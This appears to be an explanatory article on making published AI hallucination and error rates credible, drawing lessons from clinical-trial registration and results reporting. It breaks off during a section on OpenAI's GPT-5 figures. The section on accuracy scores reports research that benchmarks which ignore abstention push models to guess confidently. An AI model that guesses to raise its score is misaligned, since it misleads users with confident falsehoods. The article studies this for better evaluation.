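# Making published hallucination and error rates for AI models credible

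## What a published error rate means and when it can be believed

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. Researchers use the word *hallucination* for a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Examples include a made-up court case in a legal brief and a drug dose in a patient summary that appears nowhere in the patient's record.

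Developers publish figures for how often their models hallucinate, usually in a system card, a document released with a model to report its tests and safety measures. Buyers rely on these figures, and outsiders can rarely check them. Drug trials had a similar problem because sponsors could choose which results to show, and reforms introduced advance registration of trials, compulsory reporting of results and access to data. Some researchers now want the same for AI. A more basic problem is that a phrase like "a 5% hallucination rate" leaves out most of what a reader needs to understand what the 5% measures.

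### False about the world, or false to the document

OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied a research paper, defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements". Checking for them means comparing an answer with real-world facts. A summary must instead be checked against the document it summarises. One survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), calls the first kind of failure factuality hallucination and the second faithfulness hallucination.

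The two checks can give different results. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document which states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a user asks where the games took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, the answer is true but is still a hallucination, because it isn't in the document. In the second example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. By late 2024 that answer is wrong, but it matches the training data, so *HalluLens* counts it as a failure of factuality rather than a hallucination.

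There is a decent argument for their stricter usage, since the two faults need different repairs. A model can avoid inventing things by abstaining, while an out-of-date model needs new information. But the stricter usage makes a published rate harder to check, because outsiders seldom know what a model's training data contained. Bang and colleagues themselves have to assume that it included Wikipedia. It is easier to check whether an answer is true, since anyone can look up where the Olympics were held.

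*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) reduces these disputes to three choices behind every definition, stated or not: what counts as the truth, which part of it the model had access to, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. A published rate is ambiguous unless all three are stated.

### Errors out of what?

Suppose a test puts the same 1,000 questions to two models. A model can answer each question correctly, answer it wrongly or abstain by declining to answer or replying "I don't know".

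| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 600 | 900 |
| Wrong | 100 | 80 |
| Abstained | 300 | 20 |
| Errors per question | 10% | 8% |
| Errors per attempted answer | 14.3% (100 of 700) | 8.2% (80 of 980) |
| Errors among questions not answered correctly | 25% (100 of 400) | 80% (80 of 100) |

Model B has the lower rate on the first two measures and more than three times Model A's rate on the last. All six percentages are correct, so either developer could truthfully advertise its model as having the lower hallucination rate. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses a version of the last measure for its knowledge benchmark (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*).

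Model B is better for somebody whose questions look like the ones in this test. It gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and the 80% describes only the 100 questions it failed to get right. The last measure is useful because real questions may be harder, and a per-question rate from an easy test doesn't show how often a model would answer those wrongly. Suppose both models know the answer to only 200 out of 1,000 harder questions and handle the other 800 as they handled the questions they missed on this test. Model A then gives 200 wrong answers and Model B gives 640.

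Real models differ in this way too. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, the small open models Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both matched the reference description on 38.8% of questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%. The whole gap comes from abstention, since Llama abstained on about 31% of the questions and Gemma on fewer than 3%. But a model that abstains often is less useful. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4% of the questions in the same test, and a model that declined all of them would have a hallucination rate of zero. A hallucination rate therefore means very little unless the abstention rate is reported with it.

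For long answers, evaluators must also choose whether to count false claims or responses that contain at least one. If a response makes 20 claims and each has an independent 1% chance of being false, the error rate is 1% per claim but 18% per response. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that gpt-5-thinking had a 65% lower rate of claims with any factual error than its predecessor o3, and 78% fewer responses with at least one major error. The two percentages differ both in what they count and in how serious an error must be to count.

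### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Many tests report only accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly, which doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. The OpenAI paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that this helps hallucinations persist. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 tries, which is enough to outscore a model that always abstains. Developers choose between models partly by these scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

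OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Ranking the models by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it made nearly three times as many errors. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that the researchers examined gave no credit for abstaining.

They propose to penalise errors and to tell the model the penalty in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, then a model with probability *p* of being right should answer only when

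*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0, which simplifies to *p* > *t*.

With a penalty of 9 points, for instance, guessing pays only above 90% confidence.

Some of the same researchers later tried this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut accuracy from 71% to 61%, but the penalised scores imply that it also cut wrong answers from about 28% of questions to about 9%. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the prompt and adapted the procedure so that models never abstained when errors carried no penalty, the procedure improved every model's score at every penalty tried.

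So the scoring rule can determine whether a useful technique looks good or bad. The experiment does not measure how much of today's hallucination comes from developers chasing accuracy scores. Kalai and colleagues also concede that people rarely attach a confidence threshold to a real request, and a model may behave differently when a user asks a question without stating the penalty for errors.

### How much of a rate is luck

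Different questions would have given a different rate. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval. If someone repeated the whole test many times with fresh questions and computed an interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. The textbook formula, for a rate *p* measured on *n* independent questions, is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

This gives 8.1% to 11.9% for Model A's errors per question and 6.3% to 9.7% for Model B's. If the two results are treated as independent, the interval for the difference between them runs from about −0.5 to 4.5 percentage points, so Model B's lead on that measure could be due to chance. Both models answered the same questions, so a paired comparison might settle whether it is, but that requires each model's result on every question, not just the two published percentages.

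The textbook formula breaks down where hallucination rates tend to be, near zero. Take 2 errors in 100 answers. The formula gives an interval from −0.7% to 4.7%, and a negative error rate is impossible. With no errors in 100 answers it gives an interval of zero width, as if the test had proved the model perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, ran simulations in which nominal 95% intervals of this kind, on tests of 100 questions, contained the truth only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was worse on smaller tests. Among the replacements they recommend is the Wilson interval:

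(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 2 errors in 100 answers, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.6% to 7.0%. For no errors in 100, it runs from zero to 3.7%, and a developer needs about 1,000 answers without an error to bring the upper end down to 0.4%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an exact method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, guarantees its coverage but tends to be wider than necessary.

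All of these formulas assume that the items are independent, and often they are not. Answers to ten questions about one document tend to be right or wrong together, and so do thirty claims from one response. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of models playing strategic games, intervals that allowed for such clusters were a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals. That multiple can't be assumed for hallucination tests, but clustering widens their intervals too. A developer who reports a per-claim error rate on 10,000 claims from 400 responses therefore has an effective sample much smaller than 10,000.

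An interval also covers only the population that the questions came from. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates performance on a benchmark's own questions from performance on the larger set of questions like them. In that paper, estimates for the larger set have wider intervals, and two models can differ clearly on the benchmark but not on the larger set. Neither interval covers questions of a different sort, such as those a company's customers will ask.

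### The grader makes mistakes too

Somebody or something has to decide whether each answer contains an error. This is the grader, and because people are slow and expensive it is often another AI model. Two numbers describe how good it is. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that it flags, and specificity is the share of sound items that it passes. The rate that comes out of the test is then

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity).

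A seemingly good grader can report an error rate more than twice the true one. Suppose the true rate is 2% and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97. Out of 1,000 claims, 20 are false, and the grader flags 18 of them. It also flags about 29 of the 980 sound claims. The observed rate is therefore 4.7%, and most of the flagged claims are sound. With this grader, even a model that made no errors would show a rate of about 3%.

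The distortion also makes improvements look smaller. If a developer halves the true rate from 4% to 2%, the observed rate falls from 6.5% to 4.7%, a drop of only 27%. Above a true rate of about 23%, the bias reverses and this grader reports too few errors.

Turning the formula around recovers the true rate:

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here that is (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1) / 0.87, or 2%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and it has long been used for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to AI graders. That paper uses accuracy, so a "positive" in its notation is a correct answer and the two grader numbers swap places.

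Nobody knows the AI grader's sensitivity and specificity exactly. They are estimated from a calibration set, a batch of answers that both humans and the grader have judged, and those estimates have their own error. If the specificity in the example were really 0.98, an observed 4.7% would mean a true rate of 3.1%. If it were 0.96, the true rate would be 0.9%. Lee and colleagues therefore build an interval that includes the uncertainty from both the calibration set and the test. In one of their examples, about 200 human labels give an interval just under ten percentage points wide. That may be narrow enough for an accuracy score, but it is far too wide for a 2% error rate. Applying their variance formula to the example above, with 1,000 test items and 400 human labels split evenly between false and sound claims, gives an interval from zero to roughly 5%. About three quarters of the variance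 comes from uncertainty about the specificity, so extra labels should go mostly to sound claims.

A grader's calibration on one model's answers may not hold for another's. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of answers changes, if the grader's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested that condition and found that it can fail badly. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On a set of biology questions, this value for the grader Mistral Large was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Dividing by 0.09 magnifies every error about elevenfold. In Fiedler's case study, using a shared calibration led to a confident conclusion that the better of two models was the worse one.

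Fiedler advises evaluators to report the grader's quality separately for each model, with intervals. Developers who compare each release with the last would therefore need new human labels for every model, at least until they have shown that the grader performs the same way on each. Published practice falls short of this. OpenAI reported for GPT-5 that humans agreed with its grader on 75% of claims, and that the grader was usually right when they disagreed. Many developers disclose less, but a single agreement figure isn't enough to calculate the two numbers the correction needs.

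### Test conditions

Everything else that can move a rate belongs to the test conditions:

- The model version. Developers update models under an unchanged name, and OpenAI warns in its system card that figures for older models may differ from those it published at launch.
- The prompt. On SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues measured errors by GPT-5-mini on 20.8% of questions. When the prompt announced that only correct answers would count, so the model should make its best guess, the figure was 76.7%. Accuracy rose by less than six points.
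- Tools, above all web search. A model that can look things up faces a different test from one that relies on memory, and OpenAI reports the two separately for some of its tests.
- Reasoning effort, meaning how much working the model does before it answers.
- The harness, the software around a model that sets its tools, memory and context during a test. For agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, guidance from NAAIMES (2026) names the design of this software among the extra things that evaluators must consider.
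- The questions. Public test questions leak into training data, which is why Bang and colleagues generate new ones for each test.
- The grader and the scoring rule.

Small differences in these settings can change the error rate. OpenAI's system card reports that gpt-5-thinking-mini has an error rate of 26% on SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, got 20.8% from what appears to be the same model, run through an outside service with default settings. On 4,326 questions, chance would explain a point or two of that gap. The default settings or a different version of the model might explain the rest.

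### Four questions for any published rate

A developer who wants a low figure therefore has many honest ways to get one. Five choices with two options each already make 32 possible rates for a single model, none of them false. Statistics cannot reveal whether the developer settled on the published one in advance or picked it out afterwards. For that a reader has to know how the figure came about:

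1. Did the developer fix the measure before seeing the results?
2. Did the developer report all the results?
3. Can an outsider repeat the measurement?
4. Does the test resemble ordinary use?

Medicine uses preregistration, a time-stamped record of a study's methods made before the results exist. This record exposes outcome switching, an abuse in which researchers replace one measure with another without saying so.

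Fixing the measure does little good if unwelcome results go unpublished. Suppose a model's true error rate is 10%, and its developer runs ten separate tests of 1,000 questions and publishes only the lowest error rate. That rate will typically be about 8.5%, and its confidence interval will be meaningless even if the test's method was faultless.

Repeating a measurement requires the questions, the prompts, the settings, the grader's instructions and access to the same version of the model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments on draft guidance, describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

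The fourth question is about the field error rate, the rate in ordinary use, which is what a hospital or law firm wants to know. A Princeton University comment on the NIST draft, drawing on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models, points to a growing number of field reports of AI agents doing worse in deployment than on benchmarks. Realistic tests are also harder for others to repeat. The most realistic test uses real users' requests, which outsiders usually can't see for privacy reasons. Anyone can easily rerun a public question set, but developers can also easily train on it.

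## Clinical trials: hidden results, registration and what the rules changed

Before a company can sell a new drug, it runs clinical trials in which some patients take the drug and others take a placebo or another treatment. Doctors learn the results mostly from medical journals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether the drug may go on sale, gets a fuller account. The company must tell the FDA about every trial it plans to rely on and state in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. Afterwards it must report the results using those methods and hand over the raw data. The journal account of a trial can differ a great deal from the one the FDA receives.

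### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles on those trials. The reviews covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers searched for an article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturer if they found none.

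They used the primary outcome, the measure that a trial's researchers choose in advance to test whether the treatment works. For an antidepressant, this might be the change in patients' scores on a depression scale. A trial also records many other measures, called secondary outcomes, and with enough of them, some will favour the drug by chance.

| | FDA reviews | Journals |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 51 |
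| Positive trials | 38 (51%) | 48 (94%) |
| Average effect size | 0.31 | 0.41 |

The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive and 36 negative or questionable. Journals published 37 of the positive trials but never published 22 of the other 36, a pattern called publication bias because whether a study is published depends on its results. Another 11 of the 36 were published as successes. Nine of those articles left out the failed primary outcome and the other two put a better-looking result ahead of it, which is called outcome switching. The remaining three trials were published without being presented as successes.

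The effect size in the table is the difference between the average results on the drug and on placebo, divided by the standard deviation of patients' results. The journals' figure was 32% too high overall, and between 11% and 69% too high for individual drugs. The published trials had an average effect of 0.37 on the FDA's figures, and the unpublished ones 0.15. Leaving out the unpublished trials raises the average from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way journals reported the remaining trials raises it to 0.41. A rule that only required every trial to be published would have left about 40% of the exaggeration.

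The drugs still beat placebo in the FDA's figures, so the published results overstated a real effect. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had never written up their unsuccessful trials or editors had rejected them.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 trials that the FDA judged positive were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were published as failures, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Six were never published, and two appeared only in a combined article that reported a positive result. The published articles exaggerated the effect size by 0.05, compared with 0.10 for the older drugs. The exaggeration disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

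Their list of the 30 trials also gives the public registry number of each trial that had one. All 22 trials with a number reached a journal in some form, and six of the eight without a number did not. This fits the idea that registration makes a trial harder to hide, although the six may have been older trials that ran before anyone demanded registration. Both trials in the misleading combined article had registry numbers.

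### The reforms

The FDA already had complete results. The reforms were meant to give doctors and outside researchers something closer to what the agency sees.

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that opened in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group of editors from leading journals, announced that from 2005 they would consider a trial for publication only if its researchers had entered it in a public registry by the time the first patient enrolled. A company that hopes to publish a success therefore has to reveal the trial before it knows the result. The rule doesn't oblige the company to publish a failure, but the registry entry lets others see that results are missing.

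Congress added that duty in the FDA Amendments Act of 2007. The trial's sponsor, usually a company or university, must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first participant. The sponsor must then post tables of results on ClinicalTrials.gov within 12 months of the primary completion date, when researchers collect the last data on the primary outcome. This applies even if no journal is interested in the results.

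The law covers trials of the drugs, biological products and medical devices that the FDA regulates. It leaves out phase 1 trials (small early tests of safety), feasibility studies of devices, trials of behavioural treatments, and observational studies, in which researchers record what happens to people without assigning them a treatment. Most of the 500,000 or more studies on the registry fall outside the law, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code of medical research ethics, is broader but has no legal force of its own. It has demanded registration since 2008 and results since 2013, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*.

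For a decade, people disagreed about which trials the 2007 law covered. A regulation known as the Final Rule settled the matter. It took effect in January 2017, and the first results under it were due a year later. The rule defined the covered trials through fields in the registry, so outsiders could work out which results were overdue. It also let the FDA fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each late trial.

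The charity Sense about Science, the *BMJ* and others launched the AllTrials campaign in 2013. Because most drugs in use today went through their trials before these rules applied, the campaign demanded registration and results for past trials as well as new ones.

Campaigners also wanted the full clinical study reports that companies write for regulators, which run to hundreds or thousands of pages, because a short article or a results table can't show everything that happened in a trial. Reviewers from Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, spent years getting the full reports on the flu drug Tamiflu from its maker, Roche. Their 2014 review found that the drug shortened symptoms by less than a day, and found no good evidence that it reduced hospital admissions. In 2016 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) began publishing such reports for newly approved drugs.

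The US regulation made less information public. It requires sponsors to post the protocol (the full plan of the trial) and the statistical analysis plan along with the results. *Methodology of clinical trials on sodium-glucose cotransporter 2 inhibitors registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, a study of one class of diabetes drugs, found these documents for 51 of the 64 trials that had to supply them, but 87% of all the trials in the study had none.

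### What a registry entry must contain

Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, set out what the US law demands of a first entry:

- a description of the trial, with its title, design, timeline and primary outcome measures
- who may take part
- the sponsor's name, the places where the trial will run and contact details.

A useful primary outcome, such as "death from any cause within 30 days", is specific enough to leave little room for reinterpretation later. An outcome like "heart health" would let the researchers choose between dozens of measures once they had the data.

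The law does not require a complete analysis plan at this stage, and few entries contain one, so a change in the analysis can go unnoticed. The maker of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine had planned one method of handling patients who dropped out of its two trials, and neither trial showed a significant benefit. The combined article on the trials used another method and reported a significant result. When Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials by the planned method, the effect size was 0.10, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.28. The outcome stayed the same, so a registry entry that named only the outcome would not have exposed the change.

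Decker and Ottaviani cite a 2022 study of economics experiments that supports the same concern. It found that registration alone did not reduce signs of manipulated results, but that experiments with a complete analysis plan showed fewer of them.

Researchers may also edit an entry at any time. The registry keeps every version but displays the latest, so readers have to look up the version from before the trial began to see what the researchers promised.

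### Fewer successes after 2000

Large heart trials provide the most striking evidence that registration changes results. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

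One explanation is that researchers used to choose their main result after seeing the data. Among the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to present those benefits as their main results, the success rate might have looked much as it did before. Nearly a quarter of the earlier articles didn't name a primary outcome.

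But a before-and-after comparison cannot prove this, because other things also changed around 2000, and any of them could have produced the same pattern. Isolating the effect of registration would require trials from the same years that differed only in whether they had to register, but here only the later trials were registered, and all of them were.

Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge this and discuss several rival explanations. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for new treatments to add. The institute had also become directly involved in most of the later trials. But the share of trials that used a placebo barely changed, so tougher comparisons don't explain the drop.

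The starting dates in their tables further weaken the case for registration. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, when the registry opened, and only one of those 18 showed a benefit. Registration can't have influenced how those researchers designed their trials, although it may have stopped them from switching outcomes when they wrote up the results.

The later trials also measured different outcomes. On a rough count from the tables, about half of the earlier trials measured blood pressure, weight, artery width or similar outcomes, which are easier to change than deaths or heart attacks, while only four of the later trials did. This explains little of the fall in successes, because among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks or similar events, successes still dropped from seven out of 14 to one out of 21.

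Disappointing results are normal in very large trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 such trials (about 28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Even compared with that, 8% looks low. Registration may well be part of the reason, but we can't tell from these 55 trials how much it contributed.

### Results that just pass the test

Decker and Ottaviani tried a more direct approach, comparing registered trials with unregistered ones. Their comparison uses the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the treatment makes no difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

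Suppose some researchers try different analyses until one passes, which is known as p-hacking, or keep quiet about results that narrowly miss. Too many results will then lie just on the successful side of the threshold. To see this more clearly, Decker and Ottaviani converted each p-value into a z-score:

*z* = −Φ⁻¹(*p*/2),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A p-value of 0.05 becomes a z-score of 1.96, and smaller p-values become larger z-scores. If nobody interferes, the number of results should change smoothly as *z* passes 1.96.

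One study examined 10,120 p-values for the primary outcomes of 4,810 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. The number of results jumped at a z-score of 1.96 (p = 0.05) in trials registered after they started, but not in trials registered in advance. Secondary outcomes showed no jump in either group, as one would expect if researchers mostly manipulate the results that decide a drug's fate.

Unusual reporting can distort such tests. The researchers left out 25 trials by Colgate-Palmolive because including them would have produced a false spike at the threshold. The company had entered a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results, presumably to mean "0.05 or less".

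The difference between the groups persisted when Decker and Ottaviani allowed for other signs of careful research, such as blinding and independent monitoring of the data, and also when they allowed for differences between sponsors. This is better evidence than the heart trials provide, because it doesn't depend on comparing one era with another. It still isn't proof, because a sponsor may register in advance the trials it was going to run carefully anyway. Decker and Ottaviani say they lack the kind of outside variation that would rule this out.

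Researchers can misreport results and still produce a smooth curve. If they replace a failed outcome with one whose p-value is 0.001, the switch leaves no trace near 0.05. Readers can detect it only by comparing the article with the original registry entry.

Other research is divided on whether registration reduces bias. Decker and Ottaviani cite a 2015 study that found no effect of the journals' registration requirement on publication bias. They also cite a 2022 study of antidepressants and antipsychotics in which advance registration reduced the tendency of trials to favour their sponsors' drugs.

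### Registered one way, reported another

In late 2015 a team at Oxford checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). For each of the 67 trials, they looked in the article for every outcome that the researchers had named in the protocol or registry before the trial started. This took between one and seven hours per trial. Since there can be good reasons to change outcomes, a trial failed the check only if the article didn't disclose the change.

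Fifty-eight of the 67 trials failed the team's check of how their outcomes were reported. The trials' articles correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without disclosing that they were new, an average of 5.4 per trial. The team added two measures to its own study after it had started, and identified them in its article.

An undisclosed change isn't necessarily dishonest, and most of the discrepancies concerned secondary outcomes. The team didn't assess whether the changes made the treatments look better. Eight studies in an earlier review, which Goldacre and colleagues cite, did examine this, and they found that switching favoured significant results in about half the trials.

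The team then sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* published most of the letters it received but took five months on average. All five journals had endorsed the reporting standard that the articles broke. Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that they use their own judgement about which outcomes to report.

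More recent figures cover a wider range of journals. In *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, Cristea, Naudet and colleagues drew a random sample of 130 trials published in 2024 across all medical specialties. Trialists had registered 69 of them (53%) in advance or within 30 days of the start. An older estimate for 2005 to 2017 was 21%, so timely registration has become much more common. Among trials registered late, the median delay was 632 days.

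Of the 69 trials with advance registration, 24 (35%) had at least one substantive discrepancy between the primary outcomes in the registry and those in the article. In eight more, the article or the registry entry was too vague to compare. That leaves 37 trials, or 28% of the whole sample, whose researchers registered in advance and reported the primary outcomes they had registered. With only 130 trials in the sample, the 95% Wilson interval for this share is 21% to 37%.

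Registration therefore makes switching detectable, but someone has to check the registry. DeVito and Salholz-Hillel, in *The Use and Misuse of Clinical Trial Registries*, call registration a "checkbox exercise" if nobody engages with it further. Even specialists often don't use registries. Of 223 systematic reviews, which are meant to gather all the evidence on a medical question, 116 did not report searching a registry for unpublished trials.

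An alternative is the Registered Report, in which a journal reviews the question and methods and decides whether to publish before the study begins, so the results are not part of the decision. Turner and colleagues recommend this in their 2022 follow-up because registries alone leave editors free to prefer positive findings. By then, more than 300 journals offered the format, but few major medical journals had taken it up.

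### Late results and missing results

Many sponsors have not met the legal duty to post results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, used the Final Rule's definitions to identify all 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 40.9% of these trials, and had posted them either on time or late for 63.8%. The on-time share had stopped rising in mid-2018.

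After adjustment for other differences, companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and hospitals. Sponsors with many registered trials did far better than those with few, which suggests that much of the failure comes from a lack of staff and routine rather than a wish to hide results. The US government did worst, meeting the deadline for 31.4% of its own trials.

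DeVito and colleagues looked only at the registry, and results that are late there may still appear in a journal. For many trials, however, the registry is the only place where results ever appear, and its entries tend to be more complete than journal articles.

### Medical AI and prediction models

Researchers who test AI in medicine can use the same registries, and some of their studies fall under the same rules. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies in reported results between trial registries and journal articles*, identified 28,248 publications on AI in clinical settings. Only 1,863 (about 7%) gave a trial registration number. Many of the others were probably not trials and didn't need one, so the 7% is not a compliance rate. When He and colleagues compared articles with registry entries, they found selective reporting in 53.6% of cases. They also warn that articles understated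 the frequency of adverse events.

Clinical prediction models are closer to the subject of AI error rates. These are formulas or machine-learning systems that estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a condition, and their developers publish accuracy figures for them. In *Planned but ever published?*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2024) found 928 observational studies on ClinicalTrials.gov that planned to build or test such a model, but could match only 137 to a published article on the model.

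Many of the studies were recent, so White and colleagues estimated the share published within a given time of starting. It was 2.8% at two years, 12.3% at five and about 27% at ten. Some of the missing studies may have run out of money or patients, and the search may have overlooked some articles. But if disappointing models are less likely to be published, the published accuracy figures will be too high for the same reason that the antidepressants' effect sizes were.

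Without registration, nobody could have counted the missing studies. But registering a study did not oblige researchers to report its results, because US law does not require results from observational studies. Only 7.4% of the records stated a plan to share data on individual participants. In 74 cases, researchers registered the study after completing it, so the entry could not commit them to a plan in advance.

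### What made sponsors comply

The journal editors had the quickest success. In 2005, as their rule took effect, the number of registered trials rose by 73% in five months. The rule needed no new law or inspectorate, because researchers who ignored it risked losing publications they needed. But it depends on editors to apply it. Cristea and colleagues found 24 trials in their sample that had not been registered in advance, even though the journals that published them required it in their own instructions.

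A legal duty to post results seems to make sponsors more likely to post them, even when nobody enforces it. In the study of diabetes drugs, sponsors posted results for 110 of the 124 trials that the US law covered (88%) and for 177 of the other 687 completed trials (26%). The two groups differ in other ways, so the law may not account for the whole gap. But DeVito and colleagues saw submissions rise steeply as the 12-month deadline approached, which is hard to explain without the deadline.

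The law is less effective elsewhere. *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (Bruckner, 2026) cites a study that found half of all medicine trials in Europe violated a new transparency law. Twenty health groups complained to the EMA in June 2026, and a month later the agency announced measures to improve reporting.

The FDA publishes no running count of late results, so researchers at Oxford's Bennett Institute built a public one. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* carries the AllTrials label and lists overdue trials by sponsor, along with the fines the government could have imposed. The tracker depends on the Final Rule, because nobody could confidently name offenders until the regulation clarified which trials had to report results.

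Reporting has improved since 2019, when 36% of due results were missing. *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, a post by the campaign group TranspariMED, cites a widely used independent tracker, where the figure is now 21.5%. The FDA estimates 29.6%, but the law firm King & Spalding noted that the agency has not said which period this covers, so the two figures can't be compared directly. It isn't clear how much of the improvement is due to tracking.

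Penalties have played the smallest part, although the law allows large fines. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a survey of US academic centres, gives the current maximum as $14,724 per study per day. A sponsor one year late with a single trial could owe about $5.4 million. According to TranspariMED, the FDA had sent eight warning letters and imposed no fines as of May 2026. The group blames the wording of the law, which requires officials to search each trial's files before they can be sure the law covers it.

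The FDA has recently become more active. On 30 March 2026 it messaged more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials whose results appeared to be missing. The messages asked for voluntary compliance and let the agency avoid reviewing each case. Till Bruckner, the founder of TranspariMED, had suggested this approach and expected it to bring out hundreds of results. Christopher Morten, a law professor at New York University, worried that it might be "more symbolic than substantive". *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency followed up in October with formal noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex.

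Funders can also put pressure on universities, which depend on their grants. A 2022 government audit found that the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, had not made sure the trials it paid for followed the reporting rules. The agency has since sent more than 300 letters about possible violations.

None of these measures is as effective as the requirement that gave Turner and colleagues their data. The FDA can see a new drug's failed trials without chasing or fining companies, because a company that withholds them cannot get the drug approved.

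## OpenAI's hallucination figures from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI chooses which of its hallucination tests to disclose and how to describe them. Between August 2025 and September 2026, it changed the questions, the definition of an error and how it presented the results, so readers can't tell how much of the change in the published figures came from better models.

### GPT-5 on ordinary requests

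To measure GPT-5's hallucinations, OpenAI used prompts representative of the requests people send to ChatGPT. The tested models could search the web. A grading model, which could also search, picked out the factual claims in each response and looked for minor and major errors. OpenAI published results for the older models and the two versions of GPT-5 that replaced them: gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers, and gpt-5-main, which is faster and handles most questions.

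| | gpt-5-thinking | o3 (its predecessor) | gpt-5-main | GPT-4o (its predecessor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with any error | 4.5% | 12.7% | 9.6% | 12.9% |
| Responses with a major error | 4.8% | 22.0% | 11.6% | 20.6% |
| Correct claims per response | 7.2 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

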